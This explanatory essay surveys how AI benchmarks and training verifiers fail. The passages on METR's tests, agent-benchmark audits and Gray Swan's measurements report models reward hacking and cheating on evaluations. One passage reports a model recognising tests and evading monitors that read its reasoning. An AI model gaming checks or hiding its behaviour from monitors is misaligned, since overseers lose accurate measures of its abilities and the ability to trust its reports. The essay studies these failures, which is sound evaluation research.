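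Comparisons between companies' models can't show what caused the shortcuts, because the models differ in many ways. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, one with each check as its verifier. With the weaker check, the copy's rewards began to exceed its real performance after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renaming check, the gap stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that the verifier caused the shortcuts, although it comes from one pair of training runs on one kind of puzzle.

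### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Many useful tasks have no answer that a program can check. Developers can still apply reinforcement learning by writing a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) for each question and having a language model judge which criteria a reply meets. This can go wrong when the judge credits a criterion that the reply does not meet, or when the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important.

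In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) grading the replies. To find the judge's mistakes, they had three leading models from different companies apply the same rubrics to the same replies. They checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check, and counted a credit as wrong if all three models rejected it.

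With the weak judge, the share of credits that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15% to 21% on medical questions and 19% to 28% on science questions. The judges made similar kinds of mistake. Most often, they accepted a reply that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. They also credited claims that a reply only implied, or accepted a reply that was merely on the right topic.

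The model trained with the weak judge improved on HealthBench, a separate medical test, until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

Using a strong judge did not fix the rubric. The researchers had the same panel compare the medical model trained with that judge against the original, with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for accuracy and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

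The probable reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a reply should contain. It is fairly easy to list the facts and warnings that belong in a medical answer, but much harder to list every way an answer could mislead or ramble. A model can gain points by adding material, even if some of it is wrong.

The panel's preferences are also an imperfect measure of quality. Language models have biases, and the researchers compared the panel with human experts only on individual criteria, not on whole replies. But an arbitrary bias against the trained model is an unlikely explanation for the panel's view, since the same judges preferred that model when they had the rubric.

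These results seem to conflict with those of Arunkumar and colleagues, who used a language-model judge without harm. Their judge had the much narrower job of identifying which of ten features an explanation cited, and an exact formula calculated the rest. The judge also ranked explanations in nearly the right order.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

The same problem affects one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete in 50% of attempts, where length is the time a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it does not measure how long the model itself can run.

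Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 50% time horizon is four hours. Suppose it also gets past the verifier by cheating on half of the tasks it would otherwise fail. Its pass rates rise to 90%, 75% and 60%, and an S-shaped curve fitted to them falls to 50% at nearly 30 hours. The estimated time horizon has risen about sevenfold without any change in what the model can do. The new estimate is also longer than any task in the benchmark, so there are no results at that length to check it against.

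In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on many attempts. METR's estimate depended on how it scored those attempts.

| How cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

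METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

The choice of rule also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

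If the aim is to measure ability, cheating shouldn't count as success. Counting it as failure is reasonable, though it may understate what the model can do, because the model might have been able to complete the task honestly. But any cheating that METR missed would make even the 11.3-hour estimate too high. These results don't show that training caused the cheating, but a model that had been rewarded by faulty verifiers might well behave this way.

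Inflated scores also occur outside METR's tasks. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined records of 2,385 attempts on 15 benchmarks for models that use software tools. They found evidence of reward hacking in 67% of attempts on one benchmark, Frontier Science. On another, a model asked to design an efficient sorting procedure got full marks by reproducing a published design. That doesn't necessarily break any rule, but it shows little about whether the model could have designed one itself.

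Shortcuts raised scores by between 0.45 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the cases where the researchers could compare a score with what the model would have earned without the shortcut. These cases include only shortcuts that worked, so they don't show how much a typical benchmark score is inflated.

### Repairing verifiers and catching cheats

Developers can fix many of these faults. The renaming check removed the incentive to list trains, and a rubric could penalise false or irrelevant claims. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes using fuzzing to look for defects before training begins. In fuzzing, a technique from software testing, a program feeds a system many unusual inputs to see which ones it mishandles.

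Arunkumar and colleagues suggest another check before training: give the verifier pairs of explanations of known quality and count how often it ranks the worse one higher. The verifier that checked only the decision was wrong 50% of the time, no better than chance. The one that checked whether the features were enough was wrong 21% of the time, and the language-model judge 9%. Together, the error rate and any tendency to score too generously predicted fairly well which training runs would go wrong.

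A developer can also use an accurate but resource-intensive verifier for part of the training. In the arithmetic experiment, using the exact verifier on one step in ten mostly repaired the runs that would otherwise have stopped improving, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

All of these repairs depend on having something better to compare the verifier with. A program can calculate the correct answer for arithmetic and access rules, but for medical advice the best available reference may be a panel of models or doctors, who are expensive and sometimes wrong. Testing in advance also finds only the faults that testers or their programs happen to check for, whereas a long training run makes an enormous number of attempts and reinforces whatever satisfies the verifier.

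Developers can try to reduce cheating itself, and some seem to have succeeded. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often recent models exploited gaps in an evaluation across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large suggest that training capable models does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

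But a low measured rate can also mean that the cheating has become harder to see. If a developer penalises every trick its detector recognises, the tricks it misses still earn a reward. The detector has then become part of the verifier, and the tricks it misses are systematic false acceptances. Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. OpenAI's safety document, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its 0.8% is therefore weaker evidence about how it behaves in ordinary use than the same figure would be for a model that couldn't recognise a test.

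## Whether hidden or novel tests escape the problem

Even if no model could fool the verifier, developers could train for the tasks it grades. The natural solution is to keep the tasks secret and use new ones, and testers have now tried both on a large scale.

### The best of twenty versions

Developers can exploit the scores from a test even if its questions are secret. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model and runs each on a secret test of 100 questions. Every version has an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly. Luck typically moves a score by 5 points, so the best of the 20 should score about 59%. A developer who publishes only that score has gained about 9 points without seeing a question. On 100 fresh questions, the same version should score about 50% again.

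The expected best score is roughly

*p* + *c* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *q*)

where *p* is the versions' real success rate, *q* is the number of questions, and *c* depends on the number of versions. It is 1.16 for 5 versions, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The table gives the expected best score when *p* is 50%.

| Versions tested | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
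| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 51.8% | 50.6% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% | 51.3% |

A longer test is a good defence, but difficult tasks are expensive to write, so the hardest benchmarks tend to be short. The table's figures are too high for closely related versions, which share many of their mistakes. If all 20 versions gave the same answers to 75 of the 100 questions and differed only on the other 25, the best version's expected lead would fall from 9 points to under 5.

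Repeated scoring can reveal even more when entrants choose the answers directly. In a contest with 100 yes-or-no questions and a hidden key, an entrant could answer "yes" to everything, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score rose or fell. About 100 submissions would reveal the entire key. Organisers can prevent this by limiting submissions or rounding the scores, but either measure also gives honest entrants less feedback.

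### Private versions on LMArena

Visitors to LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, write their own questions and vote for the better of two anonymous replies. The site therefore has no fixed set of questions to leak and should be hard to prepare for. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models and found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories.

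The researchers could not see how Meta's versions had scored, so they ran their own experiment. They entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. A 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of direct comparisons, and each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is due to chance. The researchers also entered two different candidate versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

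With the same margin of error, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so the highest-scoring one may have been among the best. Choosing the version that people prefer is a sensible way to develop a product. The harm comes from publishing the score used to choose it, because picking the highest score favors versions that got lucky. A developer could avoid this by testing the chosen version again and reporting only the new result.

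LMArena also revealed its questions, because a company that runs its model on its own servers sees everything visitors ask it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. They tested how much such data helps by training a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

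Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies the study criticises, and they disclosed this. The researchers recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

Developers can also select among repeated runs of one model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. For example, the score OpenAI gave for a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns tests under different conditions until the result improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI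 gave a more innocent explanation, that settings and grading often still change in the last hours before a launch. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations have a few points of noise. That is a fair defence of any single figure, but noise also lets a developer report a higher score by choosing among several runs.

Secret tests appear to change rankings. Artificial Analysis added private test sets to its index in early September 2026, according to TNW. When it overhauled the index again in late October, with a large share of secret tasks, Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. This would fit the suspicion that their developers had trained harder for public tests. But the new tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, and the models may be worse at those.

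### Grid puzzles that nobody has seen before

Keeping a test secret helps less if its questions resemble public ones. The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known attempt to avoid this by making the questions novel. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by François Chollet, maintains the puzzles, which are based on his definition of intelligence as efficient learning.

Each task in the first two versions of ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which one rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. In a made-up example, the rule could be to fill in the largest of several hollow shapes with red. Every task has its own rule, and none requires language or specialised knowledge. People need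 about 30 seconds for a typical task in version 1 and about 300 seconds for one in version 2, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The foundation divides the tasks by how closely it guards them:

- Anyone can download and train on the public tasks.
- The semi-private tasks are for testing commercial models. The foundation has to send them to the developers' servers, so a small risk of leakage remains.
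- The private tasks are for the foundation's own competition, and only a few trusted partners have access to them.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires developers to agree not to retain any semi-private data. The foundation turns off web search during tests because a model's searches could leak the tasks. It admits that these precautions depend on trust. If the private set leaked, laboratories could train their models on it, as Lukas Donkers explained in an email to Push to Talk for *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*.

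Novel tasks kept scores low for a long time. Chollet released version 1 in 2019, and the best program in a competition the following year solved only about 20% of the private tasks, by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models got larger for years without making much progress. Scores started to rise quickly in late 2024, when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. The foundation released the harder version 2 in March 2025. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on version 1 and 90.4% on version 2, according to ARC Prize.

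Such scores can overstate a model's ability to handle new problems even if nobody leaked the tasks. A developer can have a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train on the successful reasoning. With millions of these puzzles, most rules in the hidden set will resemble something the model has practised. The hidden tasks then test little beyond what the public ones do. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' Oracle Performance Gap was close to zero when both halves of a benchmark contained the same kind of question.

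Chollet and colleagues call this knowledge-dependent overfitting, and they cite an example from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their test gives a model each grid as rows of numbers from 0 to 9, and the prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet in its reasoning, Gemini referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours used in the public versions of the puzzles. It must have learned during training which colour goes with each number.

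This shows that the model recognised the format, but not that it had seen any hidden task. The colour code appears in the public puzzles and in a lot of writing about them, so a model could learn it from ordinary web text. Chollet and colleagues say they can determine neither whether developers caused the overfitting intentionally nor how much it raised scores. They also think the rise reflects real progress, because earlier models could not adapt even to slightly unfamiliar puzzles.

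### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might first find that one key rotates an object, then that the object's position decides which side gets painted, and finally that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the corner. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter.

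The foundation set up a small game studio to make these games and tried to make them distinct from one another and from existing video games. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it. Only 25 of the games are public, while 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The designers gave the hidden games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public ones.

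The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with a typical person who completed the level:

level score = (actions by the person ÷ actions by the model)²

If the person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25% on that level. If it needs 100, the formula gives 1%, although the foundation stops a model after five times the human number. A model that needs fewer actions than the person gets a little extra credit, up to a limit. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that matched the person on level 1, needed twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and then got stuck on level 4 would score (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 15%.

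These percentages reflect efficiency as well as completion, so a model could complete every level of every game and still score as little as 4% if it took five times as many actions as the person each time. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least one person solved each game, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The score counts only actions in the game, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without penalty.

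The table shows how the best score on the semi-private games rose under the foundation's own test conditions.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March figure was later revised. At launch, the foundation used the second-best of its ten human players as the standard, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The paper's April revision used a more typical player as the standard, which put Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. In June, the foundation also rewrote its prompt to invite models to carry information forward from turn to turn. It did not retest six earlier models because this would have cost about $40,000, according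 to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The new prompt may therefore explain part of the early rise, but it can hardly account for the rise from 1.5% to 62.7%, all of which came after the prompt changed.

The early failures suggest that the games tested something unfamiliar. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two models that scored below half a per cent. The models often identified what a key did but not what it was for. They also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects of the right shape, and the model never recovered.

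### What the two harnesses measure

GPT-6 Astra has scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. After each move, the model keeps only the notes it wrote in its visible reply and loses its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, these features preserve the private reasoning between moves and condense a long history into a summary (OpenAI calls this compaction).

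OpenAI had argued for such settings a few weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when, by the company's account, the model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. They found that the model had to work out each game again at every move because the official harness discarded its reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI says it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its own products.

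This is a strong argument for anyone who wants to know how a model will perform in use. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, but nobody would take that as a measure of their intelligence. The foundation holds that a truly general system should manage with a minimal interface, and that only a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies. But it has not insisted on that interface alone. Chollet told The Decoder, in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that general settings available to every customer are acceptable if testers report them clearly, but that a harness made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, is not.

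One of the foundation's tests shows why custom harnesses are excluded. With a harness built by researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game, compared with 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited only the first game. The foundation also published a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves, to show that scores on those games prove nothing. Strands Agents, which makes software for running models, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its general-purpose harness. This claim is hard to interpret for the same reason, since the result would be impressive on hidden games but much less so on public ones.

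News reports often mixed these conditions. The Decoder's article compared OpenAI's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure was for the public games and Anthropic's was for the semi-private ones. It is unclear which set is harder, because the paper says the foundation made the public games easier, while the foundation's later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. A comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% also circulated widely, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, as TNW pointed out when it corrected its coverage.

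Astra's scores depended heavily on the harness. The foundation ran the model at six reasoning settings. With the Provider Adapter, the scores ranged from 96.7% with no extra reasoning to 99.9% at the "high" setting, and the maximum setting gave 98.6%. With the Standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The much-quoted 99.9% is also the best of six runs, though picking the best run adds only a point or two here.

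Astra must have contributed a great deal to the result itself, since OpenAI's similar settings took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3% on the public games. TNW's headline therefore goes too far in crediting the harness and not the model. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A measure of efficiency that included cost would still have favoured the people by a wide margin.

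The foundation called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### Progress, or practice at a known format

Scores rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months. Models may have become much better at handling unfamiliar situations, or developers may have trained them on games like these. Hidden games are new tasks, but after March 2026 they were no longer a new kind of task, so whether novelty protects a benchmark depends on which explanation is right.

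Developers could have trained for it, since the public games show the format and a company could have written thousands of similar ones. The foundation built its game engine to run at 1,000 frames a second and to score play automatically, so games of this type are well suited to RLVR. *ARC-AGI-3* calls such preparation domain-specific overfitting and says that the official leaderboard tries to discount it. The foundation can refuse a harness written for the games, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data.

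The best independent evidence comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic, unlike the developers of earlier models, could have seen the format of ARC-AGI-3 while working on Opus 5. On Witness, Opus 5 scored 43.4, about level with Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was what one would expect from training on a particular type of puzzle.

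Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the weak result on one game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. He added that a puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less. They seem to agree that the model's improvement extended beyond ARC-AGI-3 and that ARC-AGI-3 overstated it. However, the two benchmarks have different scales, so a smaller gain in points on Witness is weaker evidence of overstatement than it looks.

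Astra's other results are similarly mixed. In early September 2026, it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index, the same as the model it replaced, according to TNW. If ARC-AGI-3 measured an ability that governs most intellectual work, an eightfold rise on that test should have come with a higher index score. Astra made fewer false statements on a test of knowledge and did better on long office projects, but it got worse on a set of economically important tasks. The index consisted largely of work that developers had been training for all along, so there may have been less room for a sudden gain.

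There is also good evidence of real progress. The hidden games require a player to explore, guess the goal and abandon wrong ideas, and nobody has found a trick that solves them all. Astra wrote compact notes in its own notation, recording where objects were and the order to move them in. ARC Prize considers the result a step change in what models can do. OpenAI also points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended, although that data may have covered the first game in the series.

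The two explanations are compatible. A model that practises on thousands of invented games may learn to explore and test its guesses, which would help it elsewhere. The results on Witness suggest that some of the gain carries over, but not all of it. In the ten-unit example, *t* would be above 0 and below 3. Testers could check this by building several interactive benchmarks with quite different formats, publishing nothing about them, and running them on models from before and after March 2026. If the newer models led by as much on those as on ARC-AGI-3, the progress would be general.

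The foundation checks for overfitting by tracking the gap between public and semi-private scores, and treats a shrinking gap as a sign that the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This check can't distinguish a model that has practised the format thoroughly from one that is simply intelligent, because either would do well on both sets.

New versions also stay difficult for less time than they used to. Version 1 remained difficult for about five years. A model passed 90% on version 2 after 16 months, and on version 3 after less than six months with the Provider Adapter. In the summer, Alberto had guessed from the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would saturate version 3 by the end of the year. The foundation plans to release a new version about once a year, and each requires new ideas, designers and hundreds of human testers. A developer only needs to adapt its practice material to the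 new format, so the foundation probably has the harder job.

### Hard problems and unsolved ones

A benchmark can also rely on difficulty. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The problems in its hardest group, Tier 4, could take a specialist weeks. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

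The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark between them. The June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would have been only about 9% on the rest, so the corrections explain very little of the rise.

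Access to the problems is a more serious concern. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see most of the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI withheld a smaller part. Epoch AI acknowledged the arrangement only after outsiders had begun to cite OpenAI's results. It said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but nobody outside the company can verify that it didn't. Even a researcher who kept to the agreement could have used the problems to decide which kinds of mathematics the models should practise.

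A model that solves 97.6% of 43 problems has missed about one, so it must have solved nearly all of those that Epoch AI kept back. Leaked solutions can't explain that, although practice on similar problems could. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 83% on FrontierMath, by OpenAI's own revised figure. That is also well beyond what any model could do in 2025, and Anthropic did not commission the problems.

The answers to unsolved problems cannot leak, so FrontierMath also includes a set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, solved two of the Erdős problems within the test's fixed budget.

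A correct solution to an open problem is unusually good evidence of ability. The model can't have memorised the answer, unless somebody had already solved the problem in a paper that the organisers overlooked. Picking the best of several attempts doesn't weaken the result either, because a valid proof is valid however many failures came before it. It would still affect a comparison of success rates, so every model must have the same budget. And if a developer trains its models intensively to solve open problems in mathematics, and they succeed, the training has produced something valuable in its own right.

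But two out of 68 is a poor measurement. If the problems were a random sample of open questions by Erdős, Astra's true success rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. A rival that solved five would not be clearly better. The failures are even less informative, since some of the 66 remaining problems may be far beyond any existing method, and nobody knows which. Solved questions also can't be reused, because later models can read the published solutions. The remaining set is harder than the original, so next year's score will not be comparable with this year's.

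Open problems also test only a narrow range of abilities. By OpenAI's account, GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved a famous problem about graphs when it was failing at most of the foundation's small games under the Standard harness. These two abilities usually go together in people, but we can't infer from a model's success at research mathematics that it can learn an unfamiliar office system or notice that a customer has asked for the wrong thing. Few other kinds of work offer unsolved problems with as clear a test of success as mathematics, where experts can agree on whether a new solution is right and a program can check a proof written in a formal language.

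## Why realistic tasks are hard to verify

Most paid work can't be checked as clearly as a mathematical proof. Real jobs tend to have unclear goals and missing information, involve other people, take a long time, and produce results whose quality shows only later. A benchmark designer can keep these features and pay people to judge the results, or remove those features so that a program can mark the results.

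### One software fault, as an exercise and as a job

A function that miscounts days across 29 February, together with a suite of tests, makes a good exercise. In a realistic version of the task, the function belongs to a lender, and a programmer learns of the fault because a customer has complained about an extra day's interest.

| Part of realism | In the exercise | At the lender | Problem for the verifier |
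|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear goal | Return the right number of days | The right number depends on whether the first day of a loan counts | Several different results may be acceptable |
| Missing information | The folder contains everything | The answer is in a contract that another department holds | It has to give credit for asking the right question |
| Other people | None | Accountants rely on the old figures | It needs real people or a simulation of them |
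| Long duration | Minutes | Days, including corrections to past statements | Attempts are expensive, and many things can go wrong |
| Delayed quality | The tests pass | The next programmer has to understand the change | The evidence does not exist yet |

Testers can remove each of these difficulties. They can state that the first day doesn't count, so that only one number is right, but then the model no longer has to notice that the question was ambiguous. They can put the contract in the folder, but then the model no longer has to ask for it. They can have a language model play the accountant, but then the score depends partly on how that model behaves.

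Long jobs are hard to score even when every step has a right answer. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single mistake spoils the result, the model succeeds in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its attempts. A pass-or-fail score doesn't show which step went wrong, and GRPO would penalise the correct steps in a failed attempt along with the wrong one.

Realistic environments also give a model more ways to cheat. Shao and colleagues, whose audit of 15 benchmarks found many shortcuts, describe a progression from fixed question sets to live environments. At each stage the model can see and change more, so the verifier's designers have more to secure. A model that can search the lender's files for the contract might also find the test suite.

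### How SWE-bench turns old repairs into tasks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from old bug fixes in 12 open-source projects, so nobody has to invent them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the method. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users report a bug by opening an issue. Someone then submits a fix, along with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code. SWE-bench restores the old code, gives the model the text of the issue and hides the tests. A solution passes if the new tests pass and the existing ones still do.

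This is an easy way to collect real faults from real software. But the programmers wrote the tests to check one particular repair and had no reason to allow for other repairs.

OpenAI knew that some of SWE-bench's tests were unfair, so in 2024 it had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of those 500 were still flawed.

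The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests explained the small gain, so it audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One issue is a request that a diagram-drawing tool show the types of variables. The tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a solution that uses any other name fails before the first check. In another 26, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. One describes a mathematical function that misses a root at zero, but the tests also check for two other faults that the original programmer had fixed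 at the same time. The last seven had other flaws.

Those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate. The audit did not cover the 362 easier problems, some of which may have tests that are too lenient. A model that solved every other problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that score.

### Signs that models had seen the answers

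GPT-5.2 had nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the software it was repairing, had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for 15 turns, trying different approaches to elicit what they had memorized. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description. Gemini did this when given only a task's identification number.

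An experienced programmer might know the history of Django, so a model that knows it isn't cheating. Recalling a repair from the benchmark's own numbering is much harder to explain unless the training data included the benchmark. OpenAI gave examples but didn't say how many tasks each model remembered, so its evidence doesn't show how much memory raised any score. Its conclusion that progress on the benchmark "increasingly" reflects exposure is plausible, but the examples aren't enough to establish it.

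A better check would compare a model's memory of the benchmark with its memory of other material from the same projects. In *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, Heiner (2026) says his employer, Surge, made this comparison and found contamination in Anthropic's Opus model. Surge sells data and publishes its own benchmarks, so it has an interest in the result.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released the year before. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects. The original fixes average 107 lines, whereas 161 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two lines.

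Scale AI also tried to limit contamination by choosing public projects whose licences create legal obstacles to commercial use and by buying private code from startups. Anyone can download 731 of the problems. Scale AI keeps another 858 secret to check for overfitting, and publishes scores but no code for the 276 that came from startups.

Larger repairs can be written in more ways, so tests are more likely to reject a good one. Deng and colleagues therefore had people write a list of requirements for each problem, including the names of any functions the tests depended on. One task is to add Google Books as a source of information for Open Library, an online catalogue. The problem statement explains what the feature is for. The requirements specify where to register the new source, what to call the main function, and what to do if a search finds more than one book.

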